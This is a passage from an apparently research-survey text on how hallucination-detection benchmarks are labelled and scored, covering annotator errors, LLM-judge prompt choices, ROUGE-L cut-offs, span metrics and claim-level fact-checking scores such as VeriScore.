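Zhang and colleagues calculated an error-rate threshold for the judges of 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. The other two benchmarks, DiverSumm and HaluEval, have no threshold as long as the judge does better than chance. To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled all 492 sentences in 100 summaries, 25 from each benchmark. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 28.6% on AggreFact-Other. All five judges stayed below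 the thresholds.

Each cell below gives the correlation of the human label with the minimum, followed by its correlation with the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
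| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Most gaps on the last two datasets are small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.06 to 0.10 in each figure. But a small gap doesn't prove the labels are strict. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from annotators who accepted any summary that was at least half right.

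Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors in summaries that humans had labeled faithful but that contained at least one sentence flagged by all five judges. An annotator compared the flagged sentences with the source.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries picked out | Summaries reviewed | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
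| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

This is more direct evidence than the correlations, because it identifies particular sentences with errors that the human labels had missed. It suggests that roughly one in eight "faithful" labels on HaluEval is wrong. On AggreFact-CNN the figure is below one in fifty, although this counts only errors that all five judges caught. The counts are small, and the researchers reviewed the sentences themselves. They could not see the judges' labels, but they labelled only flagged sentences, so they presumably knew that the judges had rated those sentences unfaithful.

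The two benchmarks with the clearest results also have the most serious problems. AggreFact-Other contains answers to questions and other texts that an automatic sentence splitter often breaks into fragments. The annotator could not give a clear verdict on 54% of the sentences sampled from this benchmark, which left 28 sentences for estimating the judges' error rates. Only summaries that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences can distinguish the mean from the minimum. The annotator found such a mix in about 4% of the sampled AggreFact-Other summaries, while the judges found it in 47% of the whole benchmark.

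HaluEval includes reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, some of which contain leftover website text. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators checked reference summaries from the same news sites and found only 54% of the interpretable ones attributable. If HaluEval counts such a summary as faithful because a journalist wrote it, rather than because someone compared it with the article, we can't learn from its errors how annotators judge.

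The name "Averaging Bias" also goes further than the proof, which shows only that annotators did not follow the strict rule. They could have tried to follow it but missed some unfaithful sentences. An annotator who notices each unfaithful sentence 70% of the time will pass 30% of summaries with one such sentence but only 9% of those with two, which looks like partial credit even though the annotator never averages anything. Clearer instructions might stop people from averaging, but people who overlook errors would probably benefit more from checking one sentence at a time.

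Labelling sentences does not completely remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets with human sentence labels, using judges to label the claims within each sentence. The mean again performed best for every judge on both datasets, and a manual check found unsupported claims in sentences that people had labelled faithful.

Such labels can make a good checker look bad. If the human label is "faithful", a checker that correctly rejects a summary for one false sentence loses a point, while a checker that averages its scores across sentences may gain one. Agreement with these labels therefore partly measures whether a checker accepts the same errors as the annotators.

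### When agreement statistics mislead

Annotators can give similar ratings and still get a low agreement score. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) had three people rate 100 answers from a question-answering system for the Danish National Encyclopedia. For faithfulness, rated from 1 to 5, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, which looks like chance agreement. But the average rating was 4.78, so nearly every answer had received a high score. Ratings for relevance (average 4.18, alpha 0.50) and for the quality of the retrieved documents (average 4.21, alpha 0.60) varied more, and their alphas were higher.

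As with Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance causes this. When nearly every rating is a 5, ratings assigned at random would rarely disagree either, so a few small differences between annotators are enough to bring alpha down to about zero.

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of ratings rather than to real disagreement. That is probably right, but the annotators saw so few unfaithful answers that the ratings don't establish whether they could recognise one. Someone who gave every answer a 5 without reading it would have produced similar data. The averaged ratings did have a rank correlation of 0.59 with those of a language model, which would be hard to explain if the annotators' ratings contained no information. A better test would include more answers with known errors.

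High agreement can also be misleading, because kappa and alpha don't reveal a habit that all the annotators share, such as marking a summary as consistent when it contains one false sentence.

### Synthetic worlds with fixed answers

The alternative to human annotators is to ask questions about an artificial world whose complete state a program tracks. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, based on the definition that requires testers to state their reference world, view and conflict policy. The benchmark has 839 questions about small grid maps, 350 about chess positions and 529 about the Linux command line.

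For a chess question, the program takes a position from a real puzzle and plays 14 random legal moves, so that the model is unlikely to have seen the resulting position in training. It shows the model the board and asks, for example, about the position after one more move. A chess engine works out the right answer. On the grid maps, some notice boards contradict what the model has already observed, and the rule is that the model's own observations take priority. Answers must have a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number or a location, so a program can mark them without interpreting free text.

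This lets researchers change one thing at a time. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers 19% of the time when the program described the grid maps as a list of objects, and 40% of the time when the program drew the same kind of information as a map made of text characters. Human annotation of news summaries can't isolate a cause like this, because no two articles differ in only one respect.

The table shows the share of wrong answers on the grid maps for some of the 15 model versions tested, all older than GPT-6.

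| Model | All questions | Facts visible in the current view | Causes and effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 20.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 5.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 34.9% | 30.9% |

The correct answers are known for certain, but it is less clear that every wrong answer is a hallucination. Misreading a visible object is close to what summarization researchers mean by unfaithfulness, and the better models rarely did it. Those models were wrong most often when they had to predict what would happen next, such as how a fire or flood would spread. Liu and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations because they are false claims about the world in question, but many people would call them reasoning errors. Someone still has to decide what counts as a hallucination, even when a program applies the definition.

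The command-line questions also depend less on construction than the rest. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and expected answers from records of the computer's files and commands. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with a top score for answerability and a high score for difficulty. About a fifth of these test for definite answers given on insufficient evidence. This raises the same difficulty as the films' running times, because someone has to decide how much a reader may infer from the evidence.

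Synthetic worlds are better for finding out which conditions cause a model to make mistakes. They can't replace human labels for summaries or biographies, because they avoid the problems that made annotators necessary. For example, checking an answer about the number of keys in a room doesn't require recognising paraphrases or allowing for background knowledge.

The two approaches could be combined to test the annotators. Researchers could write short descriptions of a chess position, put one false sentence in some of them, and count how many of the altered ones annotators accept as accurate. Zhang and colleagues had no answer key, so they estimated the annotators' mistakes from their own reading and the verdicts of five language models.

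## Replacing human labels with automatic ones

A typical detector benchmark contains thousands of answers, too many for people to label cheaply, so researchers usually label them automatically. They have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, then use a rule or another language model to compare each answer with its reference and decide whether it counts as a hallucination. The detector under test doesn't see the reference, and its score depends on how well it predicts these labels. Wrong labels can therefore lower a good detector's score or raise a bad one's.

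### How a true answer gets labelled a hallucination

Many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Valjakka and colleagues list the rules that several well-known detector papers use to label answers as correct. Most accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer exceeds 0.3 or 0.5, and some use embedding similarity with a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.9. For sentence-length answers, the main study of semantic entropy used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference. None of these rules requires checking details that the reference leaves out.

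Overlap rules penalise long answers heavily. Suppose the reference is a single word and the answer contains it among n words. Precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so:

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

With a cut-off of 0.3, any answer of six or more words fails. "1903" scores a perfect 1, but "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" scores 0.18 and is labelled a hallucination, even though it is true.

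Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found this to be ROUGE's most common type of error. In one example, the reference answer is "1813" and the model replies that *Pride and Prejudice* "was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The opposite error occurs when a wrong answer shares words with the reference. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes", so it passes at a cut-off of 0.3.

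The effect on a benchmark can be large. Janiak and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer 3,610 questions from Google searches. The ROUGE rule marked 7.8% of the answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, marked 39.0% correct. If the judge was right, the rule mislabelled at least four-fifths of the correct answers as hallucinations.

An LLM judge avoids the arithmetic problem because it can recognise "1903" inside a sentence. But it can still reject the sentence if it is prompted to treat everything missing from the reference as unsupported.

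### Two prompts for the same judge

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this choice of prompt matters. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300, giving 900 answers.

One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference didn't settle a claim. True claims that went beyond the reference did not count as hallucinations, nor did "I am not sure". A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, giving a kappa of 0.808.

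Seven language models then judged the answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and it told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt stated that absence from the reference is not the same as contradiction, and it told the judge to count only contradictions and false specific details.

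In the table, kappa measures agreement with the first annotator, and each range covers the three models that wrote the answers. False alarms are answers that the judge flagged and the annotator accepted. The arrows run from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | False alarms (of 499 sound answers) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
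|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021–0.306 | 0.619–0.779 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194–0.530 | 0.626–0.770 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389–0.592 | 0.601–0.686 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693–0.740 | 0.706–0.764 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378–0.567 | 0.496–0.623 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213–0.376 | 0.428–0.607 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
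| Llama-3-8B | 0.227–0.370 | 0.218–0.470 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers from Mistral, whose answers tended to be longer. A benchmark that used these labels would count almost every Mistral answer as a hallucination.

GPT-5.4 may just have been following its instructions, which were to flag unsupported claims, and a one-word reference supports very little. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the annotator under either prompt, perhaps because it interpreted "not supported" more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so we can't tell from their data which model applied the first prompt more accurately. But the contrast does show that a more capable judge won't necessarily interpret a prompt as the benchmark's designers intended.

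The second prompt also closely resembles the annotators' instructions, so some improvement was to be expected. Even so, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell by a striking four-fifths on identical answers.

Every judge missed more hallucinations with the better prompt, partly because a judge that flags almost everything can hardly miss any. Another likely reason is that the judge now has to decide whether an added detail is true. The annotators could look it up, but the judges apparently had to rely on what they had learned in training, so they could easily miss a made-up detail about an obscure person.

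Llama-3-8B was the exception to the general improvement. Its kappa fell on two of the three sets of answers, and it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. Llama, like the other six judges, had passed six simple test cases that covered the rules in the prompt, so passing a few such cases is weak evidence that a judge can apply the same rules to real answers.

### Separating the criterion from the format

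The two prompts differed in more than their definition of a hallucination. The faithfulness prompt was short, while the factual-correctness prompt had numbered rules and a decision tree. The extra guidance alone could have caused the improvement.

To rule this out, Valjakka and colleagues wrote the two missing combinations, a short factual-correctness prompt and a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree. GPT-5-mini judged all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The table shows its kappa with the annotator for each prompt.

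| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the reference | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the long ones. Adding a decision tree made almost no difference under factual correctness and lowered agreement under faithfulness, where false alarms rose from 266 to 317. More detailed instructions seem to have made the judge more thorough in applying a criterion that the annotator wasn't using. A third, even longer factual-correctness prompt in the main experiment didn't consistently improve results either.

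The control used only one judge. It also doesn't separate the effects of two parts of the criterion, because the factual-correctness prompts tolerate additions and also drop the ban on outside knowledge. A prompt that kept the ban but flagged only contradictions of the reference would show how much each part contributes.

### Removing the additions

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing them should make the false alarms disappear. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer from the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. It could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened answers, leaving 138 pairs, and the average length fell from 48 to 16 words.

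GPT-5-mini, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). One question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer was "Melbourne". The judge rejected an answer that also described Melbourne as the capital of the state of Victoria, but accepted it without that detail.

Altogether, 45 answers changed from rejected to accepted, and four changed from accepted to rejected. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the judge and its instructions stayed the same. Additions explain over half of the false alarms here, but 32 sound answers were still rejected without them, so there must have been another cause too.

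### Rules without a language model

Fixed rules can fail badly on the same 900 answers. A strict NLI check flagged any answer that the reference entailed with a probability below 0.5. Its kappa was 0.025 to 0.053, close to chance. It flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers, since a premise such as "Melbourne" entails hardly any complete sentence. Even with a cut-off of 0.01, which best fitted the human labels, kappa only reached 0.217 to 0.395.

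ROUGE-L did better, with a kappa of 0.353 to 0.473, when Valjakka and colleagues chose its cut-off from human labels and tested it on other answers. The best cut-offs over the full data were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in earlier papers. By the formula above, an answer that contains a one-word reference can be up to 27 words long and still pass a cut-off of 0.07. Lowering the cut-off reversed the usual mistake, so most of the remaining errors were hallucinations that the rule missed.

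This suggests that part of the trouble with ROUGE is a cut-off that researchers copied from one study to the next. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found that ranking answers by ROUGE score, without a cut-off, matched their judge's labels better than four alternatives did, including BERTScore. ROUGE's AUROC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. However, a better cut-off would still not enable ROUGE to distinguish 23 episodes from 24.

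### How far the human comparison goes

Some of the judges came close to human agreement, but mainly on short answers. Of the 900 answers, 258 had reached the length limit and stopped mid-text, most of them in TruthfulQA. On the complete answers, the best three judges had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 with the first annotator, and the second annotator had 0.83. On the cut-off answers, the judges dropped to between 0.53 and 0.58, while the second annotator reached 0.75. (The second annotator's figures come from a smaller sample.)

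Answer length seems to matter more than truncation. With the factual-correctness prompt, these judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A judge that has passed a test on short answers therefore needs to be tested on long ones before it labels biographies or reports.

The main results also depend on one person's labels. Valjakka and colleagues did not resolve the disagreements between the two annotators or record how often the annotators looked beyond the reference. The questions are all in English, and three small models from 2024 wrote the answers. Current models may add more details, or more accurate ones, and either would change the number of false alarms.

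### When new labels change the ranking of detectors

Bad labels would do less harm if they lowered every detector's score equally. To test whether they do, Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows AUROC for Mistral's answers to the Google search questions. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal states, while the detector in the first row simply treats longer answers as more likely to be hallucinations.

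| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Word count predicts ROUGE labels better than any detector does, because ROUGE almost always marks long answers as wrong, whether or not they are true. Detectors whose scores track length benefit too. For Mistral, answer length had a correlation of 0.80 with eRank's scores and 0.89 with EigenScore's. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy moves from fourth to first among the six detectors.

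Another experiment supports this explanation. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no information. After four repetitions, AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on the search questions.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, overstates the change. The figure is for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. However, guessing scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

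Not every score fell. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and the score for perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. For most detectors, the gap between scores under the two sets of labels also narrowed when the prompt included five examples of short answers, which encouraged both models to write in the same form as the references. ROUGE labels seem to distort scores most when a model gives long answers despite instructions to be brief.

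Janiak and colleagues checked their judge on 200 answers, each labelled by three people. The judge's score for agreement with these labels was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. They chose the answers to highlight conflicts between the two methods, so neither number estimates agreement on answers in general.

Their judge also applied a slightly different criterion from the one Valjakka and colleagues recommend. Its prompt includes an example in which a true addition to "Robert Downey Jr." counts as correct, but no rule for a right answer with a false addition. The judge also counts refusals as hallucinations, whereas Valjakka and colleagues accept them and Li and colleagues, in OpenHalDet, drop them. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions from one dataset when it had seen the five examples, so the label for 22% of that dataset depends only on how refusals are treated.

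Mittal and Mittal attribute another odd result to faulty labels rather than to the detectors. The four detectors in their audit of small models scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where a program labelled each answer by comparing its words with lists of true and false answers. By those labels, the two models were right about 60% of the time, roughly twice what the researchers would expect from models of that size.

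The labels do look unreliable, but to support the second half of that conclusion they would have had to relabel the answers and score the detectors again, which they did not do. Models also tend to repeat their errors on TruthfulQA, and methods that look for disagreement miss repeated errors, so the detectors could have failed as well as the labels.

### Metrics that work on one dataset

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the metrics that researchers use to label or count hallucinations with human annotations on several datasets. The table shows three of the metrics on three of the datasets. Knowledge-BERTScore compares a response with its source, and Critic is an NLI classifier trained on dialogue.

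| Dataset | Knowledge-BERTScore | Critic | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, dialogue based on Wikipedia | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Each metric comes first on one dataset. Scores are comparable within a column but only roughly between columns, because the first column gives AUC-PR and the others give class-weighted F1. Critic falls from 0.83 on one dataset to about chance on another. GPT-4 varies less and has the best average over five datasets, 0.74. A combination of five metrics averages 0.72 but ranges from 0.42 to 0.96.

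Kulkarni and colleagues also found that Knowledge-BERTScore and another metric labeled every response in two parts of BEGIN a hallucination. Most of them were, so the two metrics looked accurate and gave many of the same correct labels as Critic and GPT-4. Someone who tested them only on that data could easily have chosen one of them to label a new benchmark.

### A score for a detector and a benchmark together

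Belikova and Rykov give a general account of these results in *Mycelium*. They write a detector's score as a function of both the detector d and the benchmark B:

S(d; B) = average over the items in B of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

Here x is the input, y the output, E the available evidence and ℓ the benchmark's label. The function Π converts the detector's result into the same form as the label, for example by applying a threshold or combining verdicts on several claims. The metric μ then compares the converted result with ℓ.

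When Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a judge, they changed only ℓ and kept the same model answers, detectors and metric. Perplexity's score still fell from 0.852 to 0.584, so the score depends on ℓ as well as on perplexity itself.

The items in B also matter, because a detector may learn to recognise the way a benchmark produced its errors and then do poorly on errors that models make in ordinary use. Belikova and Rykov distinguish benchmarks by where their errors come from. Some collect mistakes from ordinary use. Others provoke mistakes, as PsiloQA does by withholding the text needed to answer a question, and others have a program or model write false answers.

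Benchmarks that mark the exact words in error add a further problem, since people can agree that a sentence is wrong and still mark different words. Suppose an output dates Curie's physics prize to 1908. One annotator marks "1908" and another marks "in 1908". Both have found the same error, but the score for their agreement depends on the metric:

| Metric | "1908" scored against "in 1908" |
|---|---|
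| Exact match | 0 |
| Shared characters divided by all marked characters | 0.57 |
| F1 over characters | 0.73 |
| Span Coverage F1 (full credit if the prediction lies inside the reference) | 1 |

Such cases are common. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps every annotator's markings. In 1,403 (22.3%) of the 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed, the only difference was that one annotator's spans lay inside the other's.

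They then treated each annotator in turn as a detector, and the reference was everything the other annotators had marked. In the 376 cases where that person's spans lay inside the reference, the average score was 0.032 for exact match, 0.605 for character F1 and 1.000 for Span Coverage F1, so a careful annotator could appear to do very badly or perfectly depending on the metric.

Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1 themselves, and the perfect score follows from its definition. They also show that a detector can exploit the metric by marking a single character inside each error, which scores 1.000 while covering 3% of the text labelled as erroneous. They recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap, which would reveal the low coverage.

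Changing the reference can move two metrics in opposite directions. When the reference grew from the characters marked by most annotators to those marked by any annotator, average Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750, while exact match fell from 0.288 to 0.071.

### A judge that matched its annotators

Automatic labels can closely match human ones when the task is narrow enough. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) studied whether models change claims they disagree with when they summarise a document. Its dataset, FaithConflict, contains documents that present a claim, sometimes a false one, as the finding of a large study. Qwen-2.5 32B, an open model, judged whether each summary reported the claim as written.

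Five people labelled 100 of the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.952 on whether the summary was faithful, and the judge matched the majority on all 100. With eight finer labels, such as "hedging" and "refusal", the annotators' kappa was 0.869 and the judge matched the majority on 99.

The judge is not newer or more powerful than those in the question-answering experiment, so the task probably explains most of the difference:

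| | Short-answer questions (Valjakka and colleagues) | FaithConflict (Zahraei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Often a word or a short phrase | A document of about 264 words |
| What to check | Every specific claim in the answer | One claim, which the prompt names |
| Truth in the world | Decides whether an addition is acceptable | Irrelevant |
| Missing or extra material | The main source of false alarms | The rubric says that omitting minor details is fine |

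The rubric also specifies how to label borderline cases. If the document describes a study as having "confirmed" something and the summary changes this to "claims", the label is hedging, which counts as unfaithful. A faithful summary is still acceptable with a separate note that the claim may be wrong, but not if it continues with "however" and a correction. The human labelers and the judge used the same rules, which included an example for most labels.

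Those rules make high agreement easier to reach, but agreement doesn't prove that the rules are right. Another researcher might reasonably accept the summary with the correction, and a judge with a different rubric could match annotators who used that rubric just as well. The sample is also small, so even with no disagreements in 100 outputs, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3%.

Nobody has varied the features in the table one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. A useful test would keep the short-answer questions but tell the judge which one claim to check. This would remove the problem of additions without giving the judge a longer reference.

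## Using consistency scores to check facts

An automated fact-checking system usually chooses the claims to check, finds evidence about them in a database or on the web, and gives a verdict on each. Manakul and colleagues describe this process in *SelfCheckGPT* and note that it needs an external database and can be costly to run.

Self-checking compares a claim with further samples from the same model instead of searching for evidence, so it shows only what that model tends to write. SelfCheckGPT also doesn't select which claims to check. It scores every sentence, including opinions that no source could settle. A score from 0 to 1 serves as its verdict, but it gives readers no source to consult. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that fact-checking benchmarks typically require adequate evidence as well as the correct verdict, so SelfCheckGPT would fail most of them.

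### Samples compared with Wikipedia text

To measure what external evidence would add, Manakul and colleagues also checked the GPT-3 biographies by comparing each sentence with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article instead of 20 samples. In the table, the arrows run from the scores with samples to the scores with Wikipedia text. The first three columns give AUC-PR, and the last gives the correlation with human labels, times 100. The harder test measures detection of major inaccuracies after removing the passages that were wrong throughout.

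| Method | Non-factual sentences | Harder test | Factual sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| Prompt | 93.42 → 93.59 | 53.19 → 65.26 | 67.09 → 73.11 | 78.32 → 85.90 |
| NLI | 92.50 → 91.18 | 45.17 → 48.14 | 66.08 → 71.61 | 74.14 → 78.84 |
| Question answering | 84.26 → 84.18 | 40.06 → 45.40 | 48.14 → 52.03 | 61.07 → 57.26 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 → 81.32 | 45.96 → 40.62 | 44.23 → 49.15 | 58.18 → 58.71 |
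| Unigram | 85.63 → 80.43 | 41.04 → 31.47 | 58.47 → 40.53 | 64.71 → 28.67 |

In the first column, checking against samples works about as well as checking against Wikipedia text. There was little room to improve on that measure, because 73% of the sentences were false and the prompt variant already found most of them with samples. On the harder test, using Wikipedia text instead raised the prompt variant's score from a third of the way between guessing and perfect to halfway. Its passage scores accounted for 74% of the variation in human scores, up from 61%.

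The experiment may understate the value of evidence, because an opening paragraph leaves out much of a person's life. Curie's could easily contain nothing to support a true sentence about her wartime work. But the dataset supplied the right paragraph for every person, so nobody had to search for it. Manakul and colleagues object that no one can keep a database for every possible use of a model.

Only the unigram variant did much worse with Wikipedia text. It estimates how common each word is, and one paragraph is too short for that.

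### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Other methods search for evidence as part of scoring long answers. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into facts that each contain a single piece of information, then scores the biography by the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) also covers other topics. It uses a language model to split an answer into facts, rewrite vague references, drop facts irrelevant to the question, search the web and judge each remaining fact.

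According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators 72% of the time and was judged correct in 76 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements. If those 100 were typical, the annotators were wrong about roughly one fact in five, so outperforming them was not a very demanding test.

VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that a search could verify. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses it as the main metric, describes how each claim becomes a search query. If an answer contains T claims and the results support S of them:

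precision = S / T

recall = min(1, S / K)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as for ROUGE. K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain, usually the median over all the models in the comparison. Suppose a biography has 25 claims and the search supports 10, so precision is 0.40. If K is 20, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. If the researchers add some models that write shorter answers and K falls to 12, the same biography's F1 rises to 0.54.

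These methods remain in use. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses FActScore both to build training data and to evaluate the trained model. *IUQ* (2026) adapts FActScore to 50 of the 2,280 prompts in LongFact, chosen because their subjects have Wikipedia entries.

Much recent work tries to make fact-checking faster, because FActScore needs several model calls per answer and scales poorly with length, as *Embedding Trust* (2025) points out. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster methods. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact skips the search when the checker is already confident about a claim. Research reports are harder to check than biographies. *DeepFact* (2026) includes cases where its own checker misses critical evidence, or finds a closely matching source and misreads it.

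Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of such scores in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods meant to make it more factual and scored its long answers with VeriScore. Design choices within the metric changed the results more than any training method did.

The source of evidence mattered most for biographies. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. VeriScore labels a true claim the same as a false one if the search retrieves no support for it, so a poor search can lower the score of an accurate answer.

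A model can also raise its precision by making very few claims. One trained with a method called FAITH averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest precision of the six models, 0.374, but its recall was 0.019. True but irrelevant claims also raise precision. Removing them lowered the precision of the longer answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions.

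Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This affects research on self-checking, because many studies treat such scores as the truth.

### Costs and base rates

With 20 samples, SelfCheckGPT needs 160 comparisons for a typical biography. Using four samples reduces this to 32 and lowers the prompt variant's passage correlation from 78.32 to 76.47. When GPT-3 evaluated its own text in place of ChatGPT, also with four samples, the correlation was 73.11.

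Checking the same text against evidence doesn't necessarily take more computation than self-checking. *FactSelfCheck* found about 23 facts in a biography. Checking each one separately would take about 23 searches and 23 verdicts, plus the calls that extract the facts. Self-checking needs no searches, but it can easily need more model calls when a language model is the judge.

Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on how common errors are. If b is the share of sentences that are false, t the share of false sentences that the detector catches, and f the share of true sentences that it wrongly flags:

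precision = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this to a detector that catches 80% of false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

| Sentences that are false | Flagged sentences that are false | Unflagged sentences that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 96% | 38% |
| 19.2% | 66% | 5% |
| 6.5% | 36% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |

The first row uses the error rate of the GPT-3 biographies. The middle two rows use the range that Hobbs and Hinson quote from an October 2026 public leaderboard for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The leaderboard rates may count whole outputs rather than sentences, so they are only a rough guide.

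At an error rate of 5%, seven in ten flagged sentences are true, so deleting them all would remove more than twice as many true sentences as false ones. Looking them up instead would only take time, and the last column shows that the unflagged sentences would be fairly reliable. To raise precision to 80% without missing more errors, the detector would have to flag about 1% of true sentences instead of 10%.

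A threshold should also reflect the cost of mistakes. If a check costs c and an undetected error costs L, a claim is worth checking when the probability that it is false exceeds c / L. If a check costs $1 and an undetected error costs $50, any claim with more than a 2% chance of being false is worth checking. Applying this rule also requires labelled examples, because a SelfCheckGPT score of 0.02 does not mean a 2% chance that the claim is false.

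### Claims written by people

SelfCheckGPT has a model repeat the process that produced a sentence. The model has no such process to repeat for a claim written by a person, because it never produced the claim. The person may also have information that the model lacks.

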